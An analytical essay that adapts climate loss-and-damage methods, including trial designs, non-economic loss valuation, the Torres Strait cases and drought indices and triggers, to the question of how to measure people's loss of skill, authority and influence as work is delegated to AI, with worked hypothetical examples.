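Social scientists can often estimate an effect without modelling its mechanism because, unlike climate scientists, they have more than one subject. In a randomised trial, they assign AI use by lottery, and the group that does not use it provides the counterfactual. When a lottery is impractical, they can use staggered adoption, comparing places that have already introduced a tool with places that have not. Suppose that unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74% in offices that adopt AI, and from 79% to 77% over the same period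 in offices that have not yet adopted it. The estimated effect of AI is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points. This assumes that accuracy would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

One such study followed about 5,000 customer support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it, and less experienced agents improved the most. This is good evidence about agents' productivity but little help in predicting how many agents the world will employ.

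Both designs can fail badly when AI also affects the comparison group. In an invented example, a trial gives an AI tool to half of the translators in a city. Their average income rises from $100 to $105 a day, partly because they take clients from the other translators, whose average income falls from $100 to $85. The trial shows a benefit of $20 a day, the difference between the two groups, even though the average income of all the translators has fallen by $5 a day.

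A study of firms that adopt AI can also overstate the net loss of jobs if it counts the jobs those firms cut but misses the jobs that their customers create with the money they save.

Widespread adoption of AI can have effects that adoption by a single organization does not. A hospital whose doctors lose a skill can recruit from other hospitals, but not if doctors everywhere have lost it. Adding up the effects measured in separate hospitals would therefore understate the total. Comparing countries would capture more of these effects, but there are few countries to compare, they differ in many other ways, and they trade with one another.

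### Call centres

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company recorded a year-on-year fall in each of the latest eight quarters and in no earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

The Philippine call centre industry should be among the first to suffer if AI replaces call centre workers, but it was still growing in 2025. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers that year, for a total of 1.68 million.

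The two findings are compatible. The Philippine figures cover more than call centres, and companies may have moved work there while cutting jobs in richer countries. AI may have helped them move it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. AI could therefore increase employment in the Philippines while reducing it worldwide.

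Neither total measures the effect of AI, because neither is compared with what would have happened without it. If the Philippine industry would have added 80,000 workers without AI, AI reduced its employment by 20,000 even though the industry grew that year. If it would have added 40,000, AI created 20,000 jobs. Punongbayan makes the same point without numbers, and adds that proposed US restrictions on offshoring could also discourage hiring.

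Revelio Labs compares call centre employment with other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two moved together until ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Since then, call centre employment has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown is an unlikely explanation because it would have affected both groups.

The comparison is less useful for ruling out causes specific to call centres, such as a shift to self-service apps, or over-hiring during the pandemic if call centres overexpanded more than other employers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) considers over-hiring as a cause of the decline in US office jobs, but notes that the reductions had continued for more than three years, which suggests that something else is also involved.

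Changes in call centre employment also affect the comparison group, because half of the call centre workers in these countries who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work. Each move into the comparison group lowers the call centre line on the graph and raises the other line, which exaggerates the gap. But AI may also be slowing the growth of other office work, which would make the gap too small. The timing and the comparison make AI a plausible cause of the decline, but they do not show how much of the 5.3% is due to AI.

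A better test would group call centres by when their clients introduced chatbots, and check whether employment fell earlier in the groups whose clients introduced them earlier. It would still need to follow jobs across borders, since a centre in Ohio and one in Manila may serve the same client.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The study of Polish endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before the AI tool's introduction with the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the same 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) they examined without AI afterwards. The 95%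 confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Random variation in which patients came is therefore an unlikely explanation. An association also remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the review lists a general change over time and the season as possible alternatives, in addition to differences between the patients.

Once the clinics had the AI tool, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. This prevented doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients, which could have made the group examined without it look healthier. It did not make patients from the later months comparable with those from the earlier months. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the later period included Poland's Omicron wave,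 which may have affected who came for an examination and how busy the clinics were.

Data from clinics that did not introduce AI that winter could help separate these explanations. If their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, the estimated effect of AI would shrink from six percentage points to three. If it had stayed at 28%, the case against the tool would be much stronger.

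Some countries already collect suitable data. Norway's national registry records how often endoscopists find at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a substitute for the measure used in Poland. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), which uses the Norwegian measure, reports that there is little evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills over time. Several years of registry records from before AI would show how much detection rates normally vary between seasons and clinics. If the registry also recorded which examinations used AI, researchers could compare unaided performance at clinics that adopted it in different years.

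## Non-economic loss and damage

Strauss and colleagues could express the effect of sea-level rise on Hurricane Sandy's damage in dollars because flooded buildings cost money to repair. Many other losses are non-economic, meaning that they harm things people do not commonly buy and sell, such as health, a burial ground or a traditional way of life. Schäfer and colleagues found that slow-onset processes cause more kinds of non-economic than economic loss. If delegation to AI reduces people's influence over their societies, most of that loss will not have a price either.

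### Eight types of loss

Fankhauser, Dietz and Gradwell (2014), in *Non-economic losses in the context of the UNFCCC work programme*, describe eight main types. They wrote their report as background for a technical paper that the UNFCCC secretariat published in 2013. The types are:

- loss of life
- damage to physical or mental health
- harm related to human mobility, above all forced displacement
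- loss of territory, including sovereignty and a sense of place
- damage to cultural heritage, such as historic buildings
- loss of indigenous and local knowledge, and of the social ties that go with it
- loss of biodiversity
- loss of ecosystem services, such as the protection that a reef gives the shore

Identity is part of several types of loss, including territory, heritage and knowledge, so it is not a separate type. Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. A single hazard can cause both economic and non-economic loss. When salt ruins a field, the farmer loses a crop, which has a market price, and the community may lose its knowledge of how to look after that land, which has no market price.

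Some non-economic losses have a natural unit. Health agencies measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is roughly one lost year of healthy life. If someone lives for 20 years with a condition that has a severity weight of 0.2 and then dies ten years early, the loss is 20 × 0.2 + 10 = 14 disability-adjusted life years. Social ties have no comparable unit, because their value lies in how people are connected.

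This framework already includes human agency, but only in connection with displacement. Fankhauser and colleagues define it as "the ability to control one's location and livelihood" and count it among the things displaced people lose.

### Surveys, scores, indices and testimony

Economists can ask people how much they would pay to keep something, a method called stated willingness to pay. If 1,000 households would pay an average of $30 a year to protect a reef, its estimated value is $30,000 a year. A government can compare that figure with the cost of protecting the reef. The US ocean agency endorsed the method in 1993 to value the environmental damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

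People may not pay what they say they would in a survey, and their answers depend on their income. A family that earns $3,000 a year cannot offer $5,000 to save its ancestors' graves, however much the graves mean to it. New surveys are also expensive, so analysts often use estimates from other places. A study of air pollution in Singapore used research from developed countries and had to assume that people in Singapore had similar preferences.

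Multi-criteria scoring ranks options without pricing them. A group agrees on criteria, scores each option on every criterion, and combines the scores using weights. Zambia ranked 39 climate adaptation projects this way, scoring each from 1 to 9 on 14 indicators, and its top three included better early-warning systems. But the scores only compare options on the list, so they cannot show whether a project is a better use of money than something not listed, such as a new school. The ranking can also change considerably with the weights, which usually reflect the views of the people in the meeting rather than those of the population.

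Composite indices use similar arithmetic to compare places. The WorldRiskIndex, for example, combines exposure to natural hazards with three aspects of vulnerability, and its 2012 edition ranked 173 countries. Such an index helps aid agencies find the places most at risk, but its single score doesn't show what has changed. A country could lose a traditional way of life and improve its hospitals in the same year without any change in its score.

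Most routine environmental assessments skip this kind of calculation. Analysts describe each effect in its own terms, such as jobs, tonnes of pollution or a written account, and leave decision-makers to weigh them. Recorded testimony fits this approach and preserves what a loss means to the person who suffered it, which the other methods mostly discard. But witnesses are rarely a representative sample, and nobody can average their statements or plot them as a trend. Fankhauser and colleagues also warn that decision-makers who weigh the effects without formal tools are more likely to be inconsistent or biased.

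### Losses without a common scale

Surveys, scores and indices place different losses on one scale, but some losses may be incomparable, meaning that the value of one cannot be expressed in terms of the other. Fankhauser and colleagues suggest that lost biodiversity and lost years of good health may be an example.

Whether some losses are incomparable depends partly on what makes something valuable. If only total welfare matters, more of one good can make up for less of another, so every loss has a monetary value in principle. If well-being has several components and people need all of them, extra income cannot fully replace lost health. If people have rights, some losses are violations that benefits elsewhere cannot cancel. On this view, a nation that loses its sovereignty to rising seas has been wronged, and no further measurement is needed to establish that.

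Philosophers also test for incomparability with small improvements. Suppose a family can stay on an eroding island near its ancestors' graves or move to a mainland town with a good hospital, and it judges neither option better. If the options were exactly equal in value, adding $100 to one would make it better. If the family still judges neither better with the $100 added, the options were not equal, and it seems that no common scale ranks them. The test is not conclusive, because the family may be unsure which option is better, and $100 would not resolve that uncertainty.

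A more practical objection is that people make such choices all the time, but a family's decision to move shows only which option it chose, not how much it values a hospital relative to graves. Even analysts who believe that everything is comparable have a reason to report losses separately. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that when analysts add losses up, they make the comparison on behalf of other people, who might have made it differently.

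### The Torres Strait

The Torres Strait Islands lie between Australia and Papua New Guinea, and many are barely above sea level. The islanders' customs, traditions and beliefs, known as Ailan Kastom, depend on particular places. Floods have damaged burial grounds, the soil has become too salty for traditional crops, and the dugong and turtles that people hunt have become scarce.

Islanders from Boigu, Masig, Poruma and Warraber took a complaint against Australia to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. Australia argued that the possible effects of a slow-onset process did not make the islanders victims, and that the right to culture did not oblige it to prevent future slow-onset risks.

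In 2022 the committee rejected this defence. It found that climate change was already affecting the islanders' lives, that Australia could have foreseen the threat because communities had raised it since the 1990s, and that Australia had been too slow to build sea walls. It concluded that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to their private life, family and home, and owed them adequate compensation. Because the committee based its finding on the sea walls, it did not have to work out how much of the flooding Australia's emissions had caused.

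The committee did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because the 10 to 15 years before the islands might become uninhabitable left time to protect or relocate people. Carlos Gómez Martínez, who dissented, asked how the same sea walls could be adequate for one right and inadequate for another. One possible answer is that the damage to culture had already begun, while the threat to life was still in the future.

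The committee cannot enforce its views. In its response, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged "deeply meaningful impacts on culture and ritual" in the islands. By then, two elders, Pabai Pabai of Boigu and Guy Paul Kabai of Saibai, had sued the government for negligence. Pabai told the court that if Boigu disappeared, "I will become nobody. I will have no identity."

The Federal Court of Australia ruled in July 2025, in *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025). Justice Michael Wigney accepted that climate change had caused the islanders a collective "loss of fulfilment of Ailan Kastom". He also found that the government had paid scant regard to the best available science when it set emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. The elders still lost, for four reasons:

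- Courts do not impose a duty of care on matters of core government policy.
- Even if such a duty existed, it would not require the government to set its targets by science alone.
- The extra warming from Australia's weak targets was almost too small to measure, so the evidence did not show that it had materially contributed to the harm.
- Australian negligence law does not treat the loss of culture as a kind of harm that can be compensated.

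Wigney expressed sympathy for the argument that the law should protect Ailan Kastom, but thought a single judge could not be the first to recognise such a right. A second claim, about funding for sea walls, also failed.

Pabai and Kabai lost because the law they relied on did not recognise their cultural loss, not because culture is difficult to value. Australian courts already award money for cultural loss under native title law, which recognises Indigenous peoples' traditional rights to land. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Native title compensation in a mining context* (2026) that this compensation has one part for economic loss, tied to the land's freehold value, and another for the loss of connection to country. In one 2026 case, the Federal Court awarded A$54 million for cultural loss (Guise, *Federal Court awards $54 million for cultural loss in McArthur River*, 2026). Pabai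 and Kabai had not made a native title claim, and a better estimate of their loss would not have won their case.

In their *Notice of appeal* (2025), the elders argue that loss of culture should count as damage, and that a government can be liable for contributing to a measurable harm even if its own contribution is too small to measure. The second argument is relevant to AI, where the contributions to any loss of influence would be similarly small and numerous. The islanders' case returned to court in July 2026, according to SBS's *NITV Radio News* (2026).

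### What a register of lost agency would contain

There is no standard register of lost human agency. A register would need to cover at least three things: the skill to act, the authority to decide, and the influence that comes from being needed. It would have to record them separately because people can lose one and keep the others. A retired judge still has the skill to decide cases but no authority to do so. A newly appointed minister may have authority over a railway without knowing how to run one. Train drivers have little authority over the railway, but the minister has to listen to them because the trains stop if they strike.

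| Part of agency | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Skill to act | Share of people who can do the task to a set standard without AI |
| Authority to decide | How often people detect and reject faulty AI proposals, and whether they are free to do so |
| Influence from being needed | What would stop if people withheld their work, money or consent, and how long it would take to replace them |

Skill is the easiest to measure. Assessors could measure authority by how often people overrule the AI, but a low rate could mean either that its proposals are good or that nobody checks them. To tell which, assessors could insert some deliberately faulty proposals and count how many get caught.

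Influence is the hardest to measure, because it may become visible only when people withhold their cooperation. It also matters most to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. An assessor could estimate it from how quickly an employer could replace striking workers, or from the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxes on wages.

This register would record the same measures at regular intervals, unlike an event register. Each entry would include a baseline, who lost or gained, and an estimate of how long it would take to restore what was lost.

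### A town council that uses AI drafts

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, the council decides on building permits and grants. Ten officers used to draft the decisions, relying on reports from neighbourhood panels. The panels had no vote, but they could hold back a report until the council dealt with their complaints.

The council now uses an AI system to draft every decision from maps, sensor data and past cases. It has kept three officers, and councillors still vote on each decision. Decisions are faster, contain fewer errors and cost $600,000 a year less. But when officers work without AI, only 60% of their drafts are usable, down from 90%. In tests, councillors used to catch eight out of ten faulty drafts and now catch five. The council no longer asks the panels for reports.

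In the first assessment, a willingness-to-pay survey, households read a description of both arrangements, including the difference in speed and errors but not in cost, and state what they would pay to go back. The average is $40 a year per household, or $400,000 for the town. This is less than the $600,000 saved, so the result supports keeping the AI.

Households vary widely around the average. Of the 10,000, 9,000 would pay $10 each, while the other 1,000, mostly those of panel members, would pay $310 each. The result also depends on how the survey words the question. People usually name a higher figure when asked how much they would have to receive to give something up. If the average answer to that question were $70, the loss would be $700,000 and the council should go back to the old arrangement. A survey cannot settle which question to use, because the choice depends on whether residents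 were entitled to that arrangement.

The council could avoid relying on an exact figure by calculating a switching value, the size of loss at which the decision would change. Here it is $600,000 ÷ 10,000 households = $60 per household. Councillors would then only have to judge whether the loss per household is more or less than $60.

For the second assessment, a group of councillors, officers and residents scores both arrangements from 0 to 10.

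| Criterion | Officers draft | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 8 |
| Speed and accuracy | 5 | 8 |
| Skill to act | 8 | 5 |
| Authority to decide | 8 | 5 |
| Influence from being needed | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.6 |

With equal weights, the old arrangement scores higher. But agency gets three fifths of the total weight only because it has three of the five rows. If the group merges those rows into one criterion, with average scores of 7.7 for the old arrangement and 4.0 for the AI, and again weights all criteria equally, the AI scores higher, by 6.7 to 5.6.

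The two methods initially give opposite answers, and a defensible change to either one reverses its result. The scoring is more useful for deciding what to repair because it shows that influence fell the most. The council might therefore keep the AI drafts but give the panels a right to delay decisions. The survey's total doesn't show what to repair, but the survey includes thousands of households that would never attend a scoring meeting.

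### Free choice, adaptation and gains

People who freely delegate tasks to an AI may have lost nothing. Someone who lets an AI plan a holiday has given up a chore, which would be odd to record as harm. Climate assessors similarly have to decide whether to count people moving as a loss. Fankhauser and colleagues regard forced displacement as the clearest loss, whereas voluntary migration tends to count as adaptation. Planned relocation can count as either, depending on whether the residents agree to it.

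A register could likewise leave out delegation that people choose for themselves and can easily reverse. This would exclude the holiday but not the town's panels, because the councillors chose the AI and the panel members lost their influence. Free choice is an even weaker reason to leave delegation out when many choices combine. Officers replaced by one town can look for work in the next, but if every town replaces its officers, the whole profession loses its bargaining power, even though no council decided that it should.

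Another objection is that people may get used to a loss and stop reporting it. Philosophers use the term "adapted preferences" for wishes that have adjusted to what is available. Olivia Serdeczny, a researcher on loss and damage, describes non-economic losses as ones that the people affected still experience as losses, which could exclude any loss they no longer feel. Suppose that a new survey 20 years later finds that the town's households would pay only $10 on average to bring back the old arrangement. The estimated loss would have fallen from $400,000 to $100,000 a year, although the council had restored nothing. Users also approved of some disempowering conversations with Claude, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction alone.

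Assessors can limit this problem by testing skill and authority directly, and by recording testimony while people still remember both arrangements. Pabai and Kabai, who are in their fifties, could describe how their islands had changed because they had lived there most of their lives, but a child born on Boigu today will not be able to make that comparison.

But adaptation does not always hide a loss. Few people today miss being able to ride a horse, and an assessor who insisted that they had been harmed would be overriding their judgement. The register should therefore record the measured change, such as the fall in usable drafts from 90% to 60%, separately from any judgement that it is a loss. People who have experienced both arrangements are best placed to make that judgement, though nostalgia may bias them.

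A register that listed only losses would be misleading. Climate assessments include benefits, such as fewer deaths from cold in some northern countries. In the town, permits arrive sooner, and residents who could never write a formal objection can now have an AI draft one. This help with objections is a gain in agency as well as convenience, because it gives those residents more say in decisions.

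Such gains belong in the register, but assessors should be careful about subtracting them from the losses. Subtraction makes sense when the same people gain and lose the same thing. Otherwise assessors have to weight the gains and losses, and small benefits for 9,000 households can cancel a large loss for the other 1,000. Listing gains and losses side by side leaves the council to weigh them. The councillors may do it badly, but voters can see what was given up and hold them responsible for the choice.

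## Composite drought indices and action triggers

An aid agency that expects a drought may have only weeks to decide whether to spend money. Drought services therefore condense several measurements into a few classes, and some governments agree in advance what they will do when a region reaches a given class.

### Why drought has no single measure

According to *Drought monitoring using the Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, a guide from the UN space programme UN-SPIDER, no single definition of drought satisfies meteorologists, farmers and hydrologists. Meteorologists define it by a lack of rain, farmers by soil too dry for their crops, and hydrologists by low rivers, reservoirs and groundwater. These conditions often follow one another, but not at a fixed pace. For example, a wet week in June can save a maize crop but leave the reservoir half empty.

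Drought also depends on what is normal for a place. Over three summer months, 100 mm of rain would be a severe shortage in western Scotland but an unusually large amount in southern Spain.

### From rainfall to a score

The Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) solves the problem of place by expressing rainfall as a probability. It is the most commonly used indicator of meteorological drought, according to the European Drought Observatory's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)* (2020), which describes the calculation. In an invented example, an analyst wants to know how dry May to July was at one weather station:

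1. Collect the May to July rainfall totals for at least 30 years.
2. Fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a curve that starts at zero and has a long tail on the wet side, as rainfall does. Here its shape parameter is 4 and its scale parameter is 50 mm, which gives an average of 4 × 50 = 200 mm.
3. Use the curve to find the probability of a total as low as this year's. For 53 mm it is 2.3%.
4. Find the point on a standard normal curve that has the same probability below it. For 2.3% this is −2, so the SPI is −2.

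In symbols, SPI = Φ⁻¹(G(x)), where G(x) is the probability from the fitted curve and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a normal score. Skipping the curve and dividing the shortfall by the standard deviation, 100 mm here, would give (53 − 200)/100 ≈ −1.5, which would make the season look much less rare than it was.

A 2.3% chance means about once in 43 years, so a 30-year record may not contain any season this dry. The score then depends on the shape of the fitted curve where there is little or no data. Keyantash (2014), in *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, recommends 30 to 50 years of data.

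Analysts can calculate the index for any period, usually between one month and four years. A low score over a short period indicates dry soil, and a low score over a year or more indicates low reservoirs and groundwater. The index works poorly in deserts. If one season in ten normally has no rain, even a completely dry season scores −1.3, which the European Drought Observatory would class as only "moderately dry". The index also leaves out heat, which dries out soil and damages plants, so a newer version includes temperature.

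### The US Drought Monitor

Each week, US government and university scientists publish a national map with five classes of dryness. The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* gives a range of values for each class.

| Class | Percentile for most indicators | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| D0, abnormally dry | 20–30 | −0.5 to −0.79 |
| D1, moderate drought | 10–20 | −0.8 to −1.29 |
| D2, severe drought | 5–10 | −1.3 to −1.59 |
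| D3, extreme drought | 2–5 | −1.6 to −1.99 |
| D4, exceptional drought | 0–2 | −2.0 or less |

The scientists take turns as the map's author and combine the indicators by judgment, not by a formula. Each week's author starts from the previous week's map and decides which data matter most for the place and season. Winter snow, for example, matters more for the water supply in the western states than in the east. The author also consults a network of more than 450 experts, according to *What is the USDM?* from the U.S. Drought Monitor.

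Expert judgement helps when indicators disagree, but it makes the result harder to reproduce. It also affects who qualifies for some federal aid, because eligibility depends on the drought classes. One programme for livestock farmers paid out more than $2.5 billion in 2012, as Hoylman, Bocinsky and Jencso (2022) report in *Drought assessment has been outpaced by climate change*. The experts who draw the map use volunteers' reports of local conditions as supporting evidence, but never change a class because of those reports alone.

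### Rain, soil, vegetation

Europe's Combined Drought Indicator relies on a fixed rule instead. It covers agricultural drought and assumes that a lack of rain dries the soil and that dry soil then harms plants. *A dataset for monitoring agricultural drought in Europe* (Fioravanti, Toreti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer classifies each grid square, about 5 km across, every ten days.

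| Level | What has happened | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Too little rain | SPI below −1 over three months, or below −2 over one month |
| Warning | The soil is also dry | Soil moisture at least 1 standard deviation below normal |
| Alert | Plants are also under stress | Sunlight absorbed by plants at least 1 standard deviation below normal |

A value of −1 occurs about once every 6.3 years, according to the European Drought Observatory's *Combined Drought Indicator (CDI) v2* (2022). Requiring evidence from more than one stage reduces false alarms, because pests or an early harvest can also make fields less green. The order of the stages is flexible, however, because the three measurements do not always change together. A square reaches Alert if plant stress coincides with either a lack of rain or dry soil.

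The indicator also has recovery classes, so a square cannot go directly from drought to "no drought". During the 2018 drought, the original version showed Pomerania, on the Baltic coast, under a Warning in July, free of drought from September, and under a Warning again in late October. The revised version shows one continuous Warning. An analyst counting events would have found two droughts with the old rule and one with the new, and disaster databases have the same counting problem.

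Later versions excluded cropland outside the growing season and corrected errors caused by snow. Version 4.1 provided the map for early August 2026 in *Europe* (2026), a briefing from GDACS, an international disaster alert service.

### Food security phases

Drought indices measure water and plants, so they do not show whether people have enough to eat. Governments and aid agencies assess this with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases. The table combines thresholds from USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2023) with famine criteria from FEWS NET (2024), a US-funded famine warning service.

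| Phase | Households | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Minimal | More than 80% in phase 1 | Below 5% | |
| 2, Stressed | At least 20% in phase 2 or worse | 5–10% | |
| 3, Crisis | At least 20% in phase 3 or worse | 10–15% | |
| 4, Emergency | At least 20% in phase 4 or worse | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5, Famine | At least 20% face an extreme lack of food | At least 30% of children under five | At least 2 |

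A famine classification requires evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. If some of it is missing but the rest points to famine, analysts can use the label "Famine Likely". Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) reproduces a list of classifications up to October 2024 with only four entries: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024.

These thresholds are absolute, so a region where a fifth of households go hungry every year stays in the same phase, whereas that hunger would eventually count as normal in an anomaly index. But famine is a very late signal for releasing money, because a district of 100,000 people reaches the threshold only when 20 people are dying each day, or about 600 a month.

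### Acting before the harm

Anticipatory action is meant to release aid earlier. In *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People*, Pople and Coll-Black (2024) list three things organisers must arrange beforehand: a fixed amount of money, a trigger, and a plan for who will receive what. The trigger is a threshold, often for a forecast, that when crossed releases the money without further negotiation.

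In Bangladesh in 2020, for example, the World Food Programme used a two-stage trigger. A forecast of high water upstream started preparations ten days before the expected flood, and a later forecast released cash five days before the peak. More than 23,000 households received enough to cover about two weeks of food, 100 days earlier than in previous floods.

In 2023 there were 107 such plans in 47 countries, with $148 million set aside for about 10.9 million people. Drought plans covered the most people. When El Niño returned in July 2026, the UN's relief chief said up to $100 million was ready for release, according to allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026).

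### A drought scheme in Niger

The World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger* describes a drought trigger that Niger's government tested in 2021. Each October, at the end of the growing season, analysts calculate an index of how fully crops' water needs were met. The index closely tracks the millet harvest. If it is 10% below a commune's long-term median, 22% of the commune's people receive emergency cash, rising to 44% if it is 25% below. The planned payments were 15,000 CFA francs a month for a year.

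The index relies on weather data and can miss a food crisis, so the government kept the region's usual food security survey as a backup trigger. That survey comes out in March, five months after the index. In October 2021 two of the pilot communes reached the threshold, and the government added the two communes with the lowest index values in the country. About 15,400 households were to receive cash.

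Researchers then used a randomised trial to compare three payment schedules. One group received four large payments before the lean season, when food from the last harvest runs out. Another received four large payments during the lean season, as in a traditional aid operation. A third received 12 smaller payments over the year. Before the lean season, the early group had 8% better food security, 17.6% higher consumption and 17.8% higher psychological well-being than the traditional group.

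At that point the traditional group had not yet been paid, so part of the difference shows only that cash helps. The more informative result is that the early group was still better off during the lean season, when the others were receiving their money. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) found that the differences disappeared after the lean season and had not returned nine months later. Every group received cash, so the trial could not compare cash with no cash.

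The early payments were also about three months late, which used up the time the trigger had saved. Officials had not decided in advance how to select and enrol households, and they still had to arrange contracts with payment providers, which took nearly two months.

Other evaluations give similar results. The Anticipation Hub, an information platform for aid agencies, summarises a review of 16 studies, half of them on drought, in which better food consumption was the most consistent benefit. Protecting people's livelihoods is harder. The Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?* reports that in Somalia, a single large payment before a drought reduced livestock losses, but payment in instalments did not. In Chad, a trial that began after drought triggers were reached in April and May 2026 is testing whether giving seeds as well as cash has a greater effect than cash alone, according to its registration,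 *Cash, Crops and Climate*.

### Hits and false alarms

Before using a trigger, its designers can check how it would have performed in the past. Suppose 8 of the past 40 seasons had droughts, and the trigger would have fired in 10 seasons, 6 of which had droughts. It would have missed 2 droughts and given 4 false alarms.

| | Drought | No drought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 6 | 4 | 10 |
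| Trigger does not fire | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The trigger catches 6 of the 8 droughts, a hit rate of 75%. Four of its 10 alarms are false, a false alarm ratio of 40%. The same four false alarms give a lower rate, 12.5%, when divided by the 32 seasons without drought instead of the 10 alarms.

Moving the threshold improves one of these measures but worsens the other. Suppose each response costs $1 million and responding to a real drought prevents $3 million of losses.

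| Threshold | Alarms | Droughts caught | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Net benefit over 40 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 4 | 50% | 20% | 12 − 5 = $7 million |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 75% | 40% | 18 − 10 = $8 million |
| Loose | 20 | 8 | 100% | 60% | 24 − 20 = $4 million |

The medium threshold is best here, but that depends on the costs. Moving from the medium to the loose threshold adds ten alarms and catches two more droughts, so it is worthwhile only if a correct response prevents losses of more than five times its cost. If a response prevented $8 million of losses, the loose threshold would be best even though most of its alarms are false. If it prevented only $2 million, the strict threshold would be best.

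This calculation leaves out some costs. Pople and Coll-Black point out that money reserved for a possible drought cannot pay for development in the meantime. Eight droughts are also too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. With 6 of 8 caught, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%.

### Drought in a drying climate

Every index of anomalies depends on which past years analysts treat as normal. US practice favours records of 60 years or more, because a longer record gives a more stable estimate. Hoylman and colleagues show that a longer record can instead increase error when the climate is changing. In simulations based on rainfall at Clemson University in South Carolina, the typical SPI error was 0.18 with 30 years of data and 0.49 with 90, because the older years came from a different climate.

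The recommended baseline is the most recent 30 years, a window that moves forward as the climate changes. This suits emergency relief, since farmers plan around recent conditions, and relief for a permanent state would be a subsidy. But a moving baseline hides long-term change. As a region dries out, the dry years enter the baseline, and measured drought becomes no more common than before. Assessing how much a region has lost therefore requires a fixed baseline.

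### An illustrative indicator of dependence on AI

Dependence on AI may follow a causal order similar to the European indicator's: people use a system, their unaided skill declines, and they then fail when the system is withdrawn. The indicator below and all its numbers are hypothetical. It covers one country's ambulance dispatch centres, where an AI system proposes how urgent each emergency call is.

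| Level | Condition | When the centres reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | AI proposes the priority for more than half of calls | Year 2, at 55% |
| Warning | Unaided test scores are also at least 1 standard deviation below their average before AI | Year 5, at 80 points, down from 85, with a standard deviation of 4 (a score of −1.25) |
| Alert | In drills with the AI switched off, staff also give at least 10% of urgent calls too low a priority | Year 8, at 14%, up from 6% before AI |

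A Watch means only that the authorities should start testing. Nothing may be wrong, and the AI may even be saving lives, just as a dry month may be pleasant. A Warning requires heavy AI use, which avoids blaming AI for a fall in scores that began when few centres used it.

This order does not always hold. A centre might cut half its dispatcher jobs but keep its skilled staff, then fail a drill because too few people are left to answer the phones. Its test scores would never trigger a Warning. Following the European rule would solve this by triggering an Alert when drill failures coincide with heavy use, even if average skill has not changed.

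As of 2026, less data is available at each successive stage. Series such as Anthropic's Economic Index partly cover AI use. Evidence on unaided skill comes mostly from single studies, such as one on colonoscopies in Poland. There appears to be no public series on performance after AI is withdrawn.

### Testing the indicator

Data are scarce partly because most records of AI use cover only a few years, while drought analysts want at least 30 years of rainfall. The dispatch service also cannot calculate a hit rate from one slide into dependence, whereas the drought trigger could be tested against 8 droughts in 40 seasons. Researchers could compare 40 centres instead of 40 seasons, but centres that use the same AI and recruit from the same schools may all fail together. Absolute thresholds, like those for famine, need less history, but someone would still have to justify setting the limit at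 10% of urgent calls rather than 5%.

A rolling baseline would make the indicator nearly useless for detecting a slow decline. Suppose that dispatchers' average score falls by half a point a year and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points. A typical year would be 2.75 points below the average of the previous ten years, a standardized score of about −0.7, however long the decline continued. Some years would fall below −1 by chance and the next would recover, which would look like ordinary variation. After 30 years the average would have fallen by 15 points, which a fixed baseline would show as a standardized score of −3.75. The European drought indicator has a milder form of the same weakness, because its soil and vegetation baselines, which start in 1995 and 2012, run to the present.

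The recovery classes are also hard to transfer. Rain returns without anyone's help, and the European Drought Observatory limits temporary recovery to four ten-day periods so that a square does not get stuck in that class. But dispatchers who have stopped practising do not regain their skill when the season changes, so the indicator might reach Alert once and stay there for decades. The authorities could then no longer use it to decide when to act, and would need to track the size of the failure as well as the alert level.

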